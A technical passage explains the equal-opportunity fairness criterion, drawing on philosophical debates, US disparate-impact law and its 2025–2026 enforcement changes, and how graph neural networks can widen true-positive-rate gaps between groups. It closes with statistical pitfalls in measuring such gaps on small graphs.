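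Long also describes a program that gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. At the COMPAS cutoff used by ProPublica, the program would pay 72% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested and 52% of the white defendants who are. To equalize these rates, it would have to raise the cutoff for Black defendants or lower it for white defendants, so a Black defendant could be denied money that an equally risky white defendant receives.

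Long argues that a fair procedure uses calibrated scores and sets thresholds according to how much each kind of error harms people. Thresholds may differ between groups if the harms differ, for example if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. This is a strong objection to treating every gap as an injustice, but the TPR is still useful as a warning. Long agrees that unequal error rates can be a symptom of miscalibration or underlying inequality, and that calibration is not enough for fairness. If the lender gave every applicant in B a score of 0.3, the scores would be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject all 30 qualified people. They could reasonably complain that the lender had not tried to distinguish between applicants in B, and the TPR of zero would reveal this.

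In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a coin example. Each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses that number as the person's score. Each person is in one of two rooms, which have no effect on the coins. Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the second has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. The expected number of heads is ten in each room. If the predictor predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half, it will identify about 90% of the heads in the first room and 60% in the second. No better prediction is possible, and the predictor treats nobody unfairly. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

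In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) gives error rates more weight. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about people, while fairness concerns how they are treated. The ratio of false positives to false negatives matters because it reflects a choice about which mistake is worse. A difference in this ratio between groups suggests unfairness but does not prove it. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants.

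Hellman's measure can conflict with equal opportunity. In the original loan example, both error rates are the same for groups A and B, but the lender makes 8 false positives and 12 false negatives in A, compared with 14 and 6 in B. Hedden's example doesn't rule out using a gap as evidence. The coins' true probabilities are known, whereas an auditor of a real lender doesn't know whether the lender has used the best available information.

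### Equality of opportunity in political philosophy

The criterion shares its name with an older idea about how society should distribute positions and rewards. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. The fairness criterion also compares people who are alike in a relevant respect, but only at the moment of decision. If poverty has already made someone unable to repay a loan, their true label is 0 and the criterion does not protect them. Rawls's principle would also apply to the schooling and other conditions that shaped their prospects.

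The economist John Roemer, in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), separated circumstances, for which people are not responsible, from effort, for which they are. Because circumstances also affect how much effort people make, Roemer compared people by how their effort ranks among others in the same circumstances. If group membership is a circumstance and an applicant's rank within the group reflects effort, a lender following this approach would accept the same top share of each group, which satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates). Roemer distinguished this from a narrower principle of nondiscrimination, under which selectors judge candidates only on attributes relevant to the position. Equal opportunity in machine learning is closer to that principle.

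### Disparate impact in US law

US disparate-impact law, which concerns policies that appear neutral but harm one group disproportionately, has mostly compared selection rates. Under the 80% rule, a common rule of thumb, a policy is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In the original loan example, the ratio is 38/56, or 68%, so the lender fails this test even though it satisfies equal opportunity. The lender that chose carefully in A and drew 40 names by lot in B would pass, although it violates equal opportunity.

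*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News Service report, describes the previous approach to employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A disparity in selection rates did not decide a case by itself. The employer could respond that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

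The federal government has since retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination* cites Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, in which President Trump asked agencies not to enforce them. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Title VII guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

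The Transportation Department announced the same month that it was rescinding part of its own rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. These steps change federal enforcement, but they do not repeal Title VII, which has expressly provided for disparate-impact claims since Congress amended it in 1991.

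## How a graph can widen the gap between groups

When a lender scores applicants with a GNN, the records of an applicant's contacts can affect the decision. If those contacts mostly belong to the applicant's own group, true-positive rates can differ between groups even when individual records are equally informative in both. Message passing can make group membership easier to detect, and it can combine qualified people's records with those of unqualified neighbors more often in one group than in the other.

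### How averaging reveals group membership

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Someone who guessed "A" whenever the feature was positive would be right about 69% of people. Now give each person ten neighbors, eight of them from the person's own group, and average the person's feature with theirs. This changes both the means and the spread:

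- **The group means move closer together**, from ±0.5 to ±0.32, because two of the eleven values come from the other group.
- **The spread within each group shrinks much more**, from 1 to 0.30, because averaging eleven independent values divides the standard deviation by √11.

The group means were one standard deviation apart and are now 2.1 standard deviations apart, so the same guess is correct for about 85% of people. If only five of each person's ten neighbors came from their own group, the means would almost coincide and the guess would be correct for only about 56%.

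Jiang and colleagues prove a general condition under which one round of GCN-style averaging makes the group easier to read:

(ν₁ − ν₂)² × min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

The terms describe what goes into each node's average:

- **ν₁** is the share of the average that comes from group 1 when the node itself is in group 1.
- **ν₂** is the share that comes from group 1 when the node is in group 2.
- **ν₁ − ν₂** is therefore the factor by which averaging shrinks the distance between the group means. It is 1 if no edges cross between groups and 0 if both groups average over the same mix of people.
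- **ζ₁ and ζ₂** are the expected numbers of nodes in the average for each group, including the node itself. Averaging over ζ nodes divides the variance by ζ.

In the example, ν₁ − ν₂ is 9/11 − 2/11, or 0.64, and both ζs are 11, so the left side is about 4.5. It would fall to 2.3 with seven neighbors from the person's own group and to 0.8 with six, so the effect requires high sensitive homophily. Jiang and colleagues present this as correcting the common belief that message passing always increases bias.

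The condition is easier to meet when people have more neighbors, as they do in a denser graph or in a larger graph with the same chance of an edge between two people. It is also easier to meet when the groups are similar in size. With the edge counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* by Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), the left side of the condition is roughly 10 for Pokec-z, where people have about 18 neighbors each. It is slightly under 2 for the NBA graph, where homophily is modest but players have about 53 neighbors each.

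The proof assumes that edges form independently once the groups are known, and that features follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. In real graphs, neighbors often resemble each other in ways that group membership doesn't explain, so averaging their features reduces the spread less than the formula implies.

In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on Pokec-z. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN to predict labels without giving either model the user's region. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the region from that layer's output. With the MLP's output, the classifier assigned everyone to the larger region. With the GCN's output, it was much more accurate for people whose neighbors came mostly from the smaller region. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* notes that repeated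 message passing can encode the group even when developers remove the sensitive attribute from the features.

A graph can widen the gap between groups even when the features only weakly reveal the group. In *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022) generated graphs in which they controlled how strongly the features revealed the group. When they cut this signal to a quarter of its full strength in graphs with high sensitive homophily, most of the gaps for GCN-style models stayed the same or fell by only a couple of percent.

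### From group information to unequal true-positive rates

Jiang and colleagues' condition concerns how much information a representation contains about the group. They measure this with an upper bound on mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula doesn't include true labels, so the condition doesn't establish that true-positive rates will differ.

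Whether they do depends on how the model uses the information. In the loan example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Suppose an applicant's record contains evidence that is twice as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. A model that can't detect the group starts from the overall base rate of 45% and raises its estimate to 62% for anyone with this evidence. A model that can detect the group estimates a 75% chance that an applicant from A is qualified and a 46% chance for one from B. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts the applicant from A and rejects the one from B, although their records are equally good.

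If the base rates were equal, treating the two applicants differently would not improve the model's accuracy in this way. Group information is therefore most likely to widen the gap when the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated in the training data.

### When neighbors pull people across the threshold

Neighbors can also change a prediction directly. Suppose a feature is +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender accepts anyone whose feature is above 0. Without a graph, the TPR is 84% in both groups.

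Now the model averages each person's feature with those of ten neighbors. Qualified people in A have six qualified neighbors, while qualified people in B have three. For a qualified person in A, the eleven values add up to 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 on average, so their mean is 0.27. For a qualified person in B, they add up to 1 + 3 − 7 = −3, so their mean is −0.27. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.30, so the TPR is about 82% in A and 18% in B.

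| Qualified neighbors out of ten | TPR |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 6 | 82% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 8 | 98% |

Averaging helps qualified people who have seven or more qualified neighbors, because it cancels noise and leaves the signal mostly intact. Averaging can therefore make a model more accurate for one group and much less accurate for another.

The neighborhoods in this example could arise even if people had no tendency to befriend others with the same label. If people choose contacts only within their own group, regardless of who repays, the qualified share of a person's neighbors equals the group's base rate, which is six in ten for A and three in ten for B in the loan example. Unqualified people have the same kinds of neighbors as qualified people, so unqualified members of A benefit too. The FPR rises from 16% to 62% in A and falls to 7% in B.

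A trained model could partly compensate by changing the threshold and the weight of each value. If it kept each person's own feature separate, it could ignore the neighbors and return to a TPR of 84% in both groups. But training for accuracy favors using the neighbors, because in this example they reveal the person's group and therefore the base rate. The most accurate classifier that uses the group accepts people in A whose own feature is above −0.20 and people in B whose own feature is above 0.42. Its TPRs are 89% and 72%, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points. A GCN can compensate less, because it cannot separate a person's own feature from the neighbors' after averaging them.

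### Neighborhoods within one graph

A graph's overall label homophily, the share of its edges that connect nodes with the same label, can hide differences between nodes. Local homophily is the same share calculated from one node's edges. Loveland and colleagues calculate a label homophily of 0.75 for Pokec-n, but many of its users have a different label from most of their neighbors.

Loveland and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, varying label homophily and sensitive homophily separately between 0.1 and 0.9. In one set of graphs, labels and groups were balanced and independent of each other, so they could attribute any unfairness to message passing. They compared three designs (GCN, GAT and a similar one) with four that handle dissimilar neighbors better, mostly by keeping a node's own representation separate from its neighbors'.

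The GCN-style models had larger gaps in almost every kind of neighborhood, especially those with very high or very low sensitive homophily. Their disadvantage was largest where a node's label homophily and sensitive homophily diverged. Loveland and colleagues report that ΔSP and ΔEO were worse by 18% and 35% in such neighborhoods. This fits the example above, in which people's neighbors mostly share their group but often not their label.

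On Pokec-n, the GCN-style models had an average ΔEO of 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other designs. Among users with high sensitive homophily, who make up 98.5% of the graph, the designs differed when local label homophily was below 0.4. On the NBA graph, the GCN-style models had the lower ΔEO, at 6 points compared with 11 for the others, but Loveland and colleagues consider that graph too small for firm conclusions.

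Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, examined what happens when a node's neighborhood is unlike those in the training data. They analyze a simple linear GNN trained on data in which everyone in group 0 has label 0 and everyone in group 1 has label 1. They then consider two new nodes that both have label 0 but belong to different groups. The model's scores for the correct label differ by:

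(k/n) × μₛ²/(μₗ² + μₛ²) × [1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)]

Here k/n is the share of training nodes with label 0, and μₗ and μₛ are the strengths of the label and group signals in the features. Every node has d neighbors. The graph's homophily is h, and the new nodes have a local homophily of h + α.

Only the last factor depends on the neighborhood, and it is 1 when α is 0. Suppose d is 10 and h is 0.8. If all of a new node's neighbors are like it, the factor rises to 1.57. The factor is zero at a local homophily of 0.45 and −0.71 at 0.2, where the model favors the other group. Under Loveland and Koutra's formula, an unusual neighborhood can therefore widen, shrink or reverse the gap, although they summarize the theorem by saying that the gap grows with the distance from the graph's usual homophily.

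They measured the parity gap, ΔSP, rather than ΔEO. They trained seven models on nodes with common levels of local homophily and tested them on nodes with uncommon ones, subtracting an MLP's results to isolate the effect of the graph. Compared with an ordinary split of the data, ΔSP rose by an average of 8.6 points on a graph of crowdworkers and 13.6 points on a version of Pokec. It fell by 3.4 points on a Facebook graph, where the training and test neighborhoods differed least.

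Loveland and Koutra also rewired the edges of these graphs to control homophily. In graphs where most neighbors shared a label, testing on people with dissimilar neighbors raised ΔSP by an average of 8.8 points. In graphs where most neighbors had different labels, testing on people with similar neighbors lowered ΔSP by 5.4 points. The risk therefore seems greatest for people whose neighbors are unlike them in a network where most neighbors are alike.

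### The usual datasets

Most studies of equal opportunity in GNNs use some of the same six graphs. The sizes below come from Qian and colleagues. Their edge counts for the last three graphs are lower than Dai and Wang's, probably because Qian's group counts a mutual link only once.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label | What an edge means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | gender | good or bad credit | similar credit accounts |
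| Bail | 18,876 | 311,870 | race | bail or no bail | similar criminal records and demographics |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | age | default or no default | similar spending and payments |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | region | field of work | link on Pokec |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | region | field of work | link on Pokec |
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | US or overseas | salary above or below median | link on Twitter |

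*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* built the German, Bail and Credit graphs from ordinary tables by connecting people whose records were similar, so the edges are not relationships between people. For Bail, the cutoff was 60% of the maximum similarity.

Group counts in the datasets help to identify which label is coded 1:

- **German:** Qian and colleagues list 700 of the 1,000 clients with label 1, which fits "good credit".
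- **Credit:** Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, lists 23,364 of the 30,000 customers with label 1. If 1 meant default, 78% of customers would have defaulted, so it almost certainly means "no default".
- **Bail:** Sasaki lists 7,104 of the 18,876 defendants with label 1. The original task defines "no bail" as likely to commit a violent crime after release. A share of 38% fits this group better than the remaining 62% would, so 1 probably means "no bail".

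Ye and colleagues read the coding of Credit and Bail the opposite way. If the counts are a good guide, ΔEO on German and Credit compares how often a model recognizes reliable borrowers in each group, while on Bail it compares how often a model flags defendants who are likely to offend. Only false-positive rates measure how the model treats the other defendants.

In the Pokec graphs, it is hard to say which label is advantaged, since neither field of work is obviously better. Researchers also reduce the many fields in the original data to two. *FairMILE* (2022) calls this "a key limitation" of earlier studies, and Qian and colleagues argue that merging the fields can distort the original information.

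Researchers have criticized the graphs for other reasons too. Qian and colleagues argue that edges based on similar features mostly repeat what the features already contain, and may add noise. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) gives the same explanation for why MLPs do well on Bail and Credit. Loveland and colleagues say such graphs may not represent the segregation found in real social networks. Loveland and Koutra note that the similarity graphs contain few people with dissimilar neighbors. They also note that the Pokec graphs lack labels and sensitive attributes for most users, and that the published information isn't enough to restore them.

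### Models with and without edges

In 2021, Dai and Wang compared an MLP with a GCN on the three social graphs, and Qian and colleagues later did the same on all six. Both groups averaged their results over five runs.

| Graph | Study | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dai and Wang | 65.3% | 70.2% | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | Qian and colleagues | 65.2% | 69.4% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
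| Pokec-n | Dai and Wang | 63.1% | 70.5% | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | Qian and colleagues | 67.4% | 70.2% | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| NBA | Dai and Wang | 63.6% | 71.2% | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| NBA | Qian and colleagues | 67.3% | 72.0% | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| German | Qian and colleagues | 71.4% | 71.5% | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | Qian and colleagues | 88.1% | 84.5% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit | Qian and colleagues | 76.9% | 73.6% | 1.8 | 9.6 |

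In both studies, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP on the social graphs but had a larger ΔEO. The increases in ΔEO were smaller in the later study, which used a different rule for choosing the final model. Qian and colleagues conclude that the edges of Pokec-z and the NBA graph add too little bias to be useful for comparing fairness methods.

Dai and Wang also gave an MLP features that summarized each person's position in the graph. Its ΔEO was 4.0 on Pokec-z, 9.9 on Pokec-n and 8.8 on NBA, in each case between those of the plain MLP and the GCN. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from the information in the graph, even without message passing. GATs had gaps nearly as large as those of GCNs.

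The results for GNNs are less favorable on the similarity graphs. On German, the edges added 25 points to ΔEO and almost nothing to accuracy, and on Credit the GCN had higher ΔEO and lower accuracy. On Bail, ΔEO did not rise, but accuracy fell and ΔSP rose from 0.8 to 7.4 points. A developer would have no reason to use a GCN on these three graphs, so the results are weak evidence about cases where a graph is worth using.

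The gap also depends heavily on the GNN's design. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, ΔEO on German was 31.1 points for a GCN, 15.1 for GraphSAGE and 8.3 for GIN. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbors', but this doesn't reliably reduce the gap. On Credit, the GCN had the smallest gap at 8.7 points, compared with 13.5 for GraphSAGE and 11.2 for GIN.

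Qian and colleagues also list the share of edges between each combination of group and label, which lets readers check for the neighbor effect. On German, 71% of the edges of men with good credit lead to neighbors with good credit, compared with 64% for women with good credit. On Credit, the figures for non-defaulters are 84% in the larger age group and 78% in the smaller one. Both differences are in the direction that could produce a gap. However, Bail has a similar difference (70% and 64%) but no increase in ΔEO, possibly because its features predict the label much better, so a trained model relies less on the neighbors.

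### Changing the edges on purpose

Comparing an MLP with a GCN on a fixed graph can't show which edges cause a gap. Qian and colleagues therefore built graphs in which they set the chance of an edge between two people according to each person's group and label. Adding edges should make a GCN more accurate for the people they connect if those people have the same label, and less accurate if their labels differ.

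The first artificial graph had 5,000 nodes, with labels and groups in equal proportions. Among nodes with label 1, edges were more common in group 1 than in group 0. The GCN raised the TPR in group 1 from about 76% to 92%, while the TPR in group 0 stayed at about 81%. Group 1 went from behind group 0 to ahead of it, and ΔEO rose from 4.4 to 10.4 points.

In another artificial graph, the edges favored people with label 1 in group 0. Compared with the MLP, the GCN raised their TPR from about 73% to 89%, while the TPR in group 1 remained at about 65%. Overall accuracy improved from 71% to 79% and nobody was much worse off, but ΔEO rose from 7.6 to 24.1 points.

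Qian and colleagues then edited the similarity graphs. In Credit, they removed many of the edges that joined people with different labels within the larger age group. GCN accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.6%, and ΔEO rose from 9.6 to 24.3 points. After the edit, the share of non-defaulters' edges that led to other non-defaulters was about 98% in the larger group but still 77% in the smaller one.

In the German dataset, they made a similar cut among men but also added 2,000 edges between women with the same label, half of them between women with good credit. GCN accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%, and ΔEO fell from 28.8 to 6.2 points. These experiments are better evidence for the neighbor effect than the original comparisons, because the features and labels stayed the same. They also show that more informative edges can widen or narrow the gap, depending on whose neighborhoods improve.

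A graph can reduce ΔEO while greatly increasing ΔSP. Qian and colleagues collected a Twitter network of 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the player's sport as the label. Using the edges raised accuracy from 67% to 95% and reduced ΔEO from 9.0 to 3.5 points, but ΔSP rose from 30 to 81 points. In this dataset, 92% of white players and 7% of Black players play baseball, so an accurate model must predict baseball for very different shares of the two groups.

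### Larger graphs from knowledge bases

Sasaki introduced three larger graphs in October 2025 because the existing ones were small, artificial or limited in variety. Sasaki built the new graphs from the people in YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, three knowledge graphs that store facts as links between things. Each node is a person, with their recorded attributes as features, and the edges are relationships such as parent and child or siblings.

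| Graph | Nodes | Sensitive attribute | Label 1 | Label 0 | Sensitive homophily | Label homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 127,752 | Western or non-Western nationality | politics, government, education or academia | arts or entertainment | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | Western or non-Western nationality | politics, government, education or academia | arts or entertainment | 0.64 | 0.97 |
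| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | gender | politician | not a politician | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Wikidata seems the most likely of the three to produce both effects. Its edges mostly join people of the same gender, but fewer than half join people with the same label. The base rates also differ widely, since 77% of the labeled men are politicians, compared with 21% of the labeled women. On YAGO the base rates are nearly equal, at 49% for Western and 47% for non-Western people, so detecting nationality would add little to a model's accuracy.

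Sasaki tested combinations of eight training methods, four GNN designs and three rules for when to stop training. On the knowledge graphs, more accurate combinations tended to have larger fairness gaps. On Bail and the two full-size Pokec graphs, they tended to have smaller gaps on at least some of the measures, so developers could often improve accuracy and fairness together.

These results suggest that the older graphs can make fairness look easier to achieve than it is. But the benchmark doesn't include a model that ignores the edges, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the graph. The new labels also share a weakness with Pokec's, because being classified as a politician instead of an artist is not clearly an advantage.

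## Measuring the gap on a labeled graph

Dai and Wang reported an equal-opportunity gap of 17.8 percentage points for a GCN on the NBA graph, while Qian and colleagues reported 3.3 using the same formula. The measured gap also depends on which people are in the test set, how many of them have a true label of 1, and when training stopped.

### From predictions to ΔEO

The formula compares the two groups' true-positive rates on the test set:

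ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

A researcher computes it in these steps:

1. Choose test nodes from the people with a known label and a known group.
2. Run the trained model on the whole graph, so that test nodes still receive messages from all their neighbors.
3. Predict 1 for every test node whose score is above the threshold.
4. Drop the test nodes whose true label is 0.
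5. In each group, divide the number of remaining nodes with a prediction of 1 by the number of remaining nodes.
6. Subtract one rate from the other and ignore the sign.
7. Repeat with other splits of the data and other random seeds, and average the results. A seed fixes the model's starting weights and the other random choices in training.

Suppose 74 players from the larger group and 27 from the smaller group in an NBA test set earn more than the median salary. The model identifies 54 of the 74 and 17 of the 27. The TPRs are 73% and 63%, so ΔEO is 10 points. If the model had identified one more player from the smaller group, ΔEO would be 6.3 points.

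ΔEO is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. In Qian and colleagues' first artificial graph, the edges put the trailing group ahead, but ΔEO rises, just as it would if that group had fallen further behind. Averaging ΔEO across runs can also mislead. If a group trails by 6 points in half of the runs and leads by 6 in the other half, the average ΔEO is 6, although neither group does better overall.

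### The threshold behind the figure

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) predicts 1 when the estimated probability is at least 0.5, and calls this the Bayes-optimal rule. This rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate and false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

For the 200 scored applicants in the earlier example, the difference in TPR between groups A and B depends on the threshold. It is 20 points at a threshold of 60 or 70, 10 points at 40 or 50, and 5 points at 30. ΔEO therefore describes a model at one threshold, and a gap measured at 0.5 may not apply to an organization that uses another.

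### Several groups and several classes

With more than two groups, researchers need a way to summarize several TPRs in one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list the summaries that papers and software tools use. For three groups with TPRs of 80%, 70% and 60%, some of them give:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | highest rate minus lowest | 20 points |
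| Largest ratio | highest rate divided by lowest | 1.33 |
| Largest deviation | greatest distance from the average rate | 10 points |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance from the average rate | 6.7 points |

*FairMILE* measures the gap as the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs, which is 8.2 points in this example. It also extends ΔEO to labels with more than two classes. Researchers first choose which classes count as advantaged, such as the better-paid occupations in a job prediction task. For each advantaged class, they compute the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs for that class. ΔEO is the average of these standard deviations.

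With two groups and two classes, this version is exactly half the usual gap. TPRs of 80% and 70% give a ΔEO of 5 points in *FairMILE* and 10 in most other papers, so values from the two definitions can't go in the same column of a results table.

### Sampling error on a small graph

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's TPR, since other people from the same population would give a slightly different rate. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of test nodes with a true label of 1, the standard error of the difference between two TPRs is:

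SE = √[ TPR(A) × (1 − TPR(A)) / n(A) + TPR(B) × (1 − TPR(B)) / n(B) ]

This formula only uses people with a true label of 1, so even a large test set may contain too few of them to measure the gap well.

The NBA graph has 403 players, and the larger group is 2.77 times the size of the smaller. A test set with half of the players would contain about 148 from the larger group and 53 from the smaller. If half of each group earn above the median, 74 and 27 players count toward ΔEO. If the TPR is 70% in both groups, the standard error of the difference is 10.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±20 points.

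A model with exactly equal TPRs would therefore show an average gap of about 8 points on such a test set. The gap would be more than 10 points about one time in three. Rotating the test set until every player had been in it once would help only a little, because the standard error for all 403 players would still be about 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,050 people with a true label of 1 in each group.

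The results of 17.8 and 3.3 points are less contradictory than they look, because two independent test sets of this size would often give gaps 10 or 15 points apart, even for the same model.

Pokec-n is much larger, but most of its users can't be tested because they lack a label or a group. By Sasaki's count, about 6,300 of the 66,569 users have both. Of these, 1,268 in one group and 521 in the other have label 1. If half of the users with label 1 are in the test set and the TPR is 70% in both groups, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points. If a fifth are, as in Sasaki's test set, it is 5.3 points. Loveland and Koutra put the share of users with both a label and a group at only about 1%, which would make the standard errors roughly three times as large.

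### Why noise makes the gap look larger

Random error in each group's TPR cancels out on average, but not in ΔEO, because the absolute value turns errors in both directions into positive gaps. Lum and colleagues prove this for several summaries using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average.

The effect is strongest when the true gap is small. With the NBA graph's standard error of 10.3 points, the expected results are:

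| True gap | Average measured ΔEO |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 20.2 |

A fairness method that reduced the true gap from 10 points to zero would, on average, appear to reduce it by less than 4. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. If a developer measures gaps by sex and by age band on the same data, the gaps by age band will tend to be larger because the groups are smaller.

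Sampling error widens the measured gap more when there are many groups. Suppose a model has a true TPR of 80% in each of 100 groups, and the test set has 50 people with a true label of 1 from each. The measured TPRs would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the highest and lowest would differ by about 28 points, even though the true TPRs are equal.

Lum and colleagues correct for this by using the variance of the groups' rates, for which the bias has an exact formula:

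expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the NBA example, where the model identifies 54 of 74 players in one group and 17 of 27 in the other, the variance of the two TPRs is 50 and the average squared standard error is 56, both in squared percentage points. The corrected variance is negative, so Lum and colleagues' rule sets it to zero. The measured gap of 10 points is no larger than noise alone would produce.

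### Why the plain bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, recomputes the figure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval.

This fails for ΔEO because the resampled rates vary around the measured rates, which already contain sampling noise, so resampling adds more. In the example with 100 equal groups, the standard deviation of the TPRs rises from 5.7 points in the test set to about 8 in the resamples. The interval is therefore centered even further from the true value of zero than the measured value is.

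Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling. They tested this in 1,000 simulations with 100 groups. When all groups had the same true rate, neither the ordinary 95% intervals nor those corrected once ever contained the true variance, while those corrected twice contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of simulations, those corrected once in 60% to 68%, and those corrected twice in 93% to 95%.

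They also trained a model on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Some groups in the test set were tiny, and the oldest age band made up only 0.1% of it. The ordinary bootstrap indicated a clear difference in TPR between racial groups and between age bands, but after the double correction, the intervals included zero.

With only two groups, a simpler solution is to keep the sign of the difference. The signed difference has no upward bias, and its interval can include zero. In the NBA example, the signed interval runs from about −10 to +30 points. An interval for the absolute gap would run from about 0.5 to 30, which would wrongly suggest that the test had ruled out equality.

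Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, also work with signed differences. They use a standard large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. The Bayesian calculation starts with all possible rates equally likely and updates those likelihoods using the test data. They present the method for selection rates, but it also works for TPRs if restricted to people with a true label of 1. In the NBA example, the model missed only 10 players in the smaller group, so the Bayesian calculation applies. It again gives an interval of roughly −10 to +30 points.

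Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which a disparity can be established. If a model rejects half of the population, a disparity can be established for a group of 10 only if the model rejects at least 9 of them. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

Another option is to report an interval for each group's TPR without combining them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of early warning systems, does this with 5,000 bootstrap samples for each figure. It keeps the model fixed, so the intervals exclude variation from retraining.

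### Linked nodes, splits and seeds

These calculations assume that test cases are independent, but nodes in a graph are not. A GNN that misclassifies one player is likely to misclassify the player's contacts too, because their representations share many inputs. The test set therefore contains less information than an independent sample of the same size.

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people fall into clusters of m whose errors have a correlation of r. The variance of an average then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If the test players in each group form clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, and the standard error on the NBA graph rises from 10 points to 14. This is only a rough estimate, because real networks don't divide into neat clusters.

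The figure after the ± sign in a GNN paper usually measures variation between training runs rather than sampling error. Qian and colleagues report a GCN's ΔEO on the NBA graph as 3.3 ± 1.5, averaged over five runs with different seeds. If all five runs use the same test players, the 1.5 reflects how much the result changes when the model is retrained, but not how much it would change with different test players. Dai and Wang report 17.8 ± 2.6 for the same graph, also from five runs. Their 2.6 points is much smaller than the sampling error, which suggests that their runs shared most of their test players.

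Varying the split captures more of the uncertainty than varying the seed. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) compares the two on five graphs, using ten splits and three seeds. The standard deviation of prediction performance was 0.25 to 0.50 points between seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 points between splits. ΔEO depends on fewer test nodes, so the choice of split probably matters more for it. Loveland and Koutra also warn that disparities affecting minority groups may be sensitive to how researchers split and process the data.

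Even different splits understate the error, because their test sets overlap and all come from the same limited pool of labeled people.

### Choosing when to stop training

A GNN trains over hundreds of passes through the data, called epochs, and its predictions change along the way. Researchers check the model from each epoch on the validation set and keep one as the final model. For ordinary models, they keep the one that predicts best, but papers on fairness methods use several rules.

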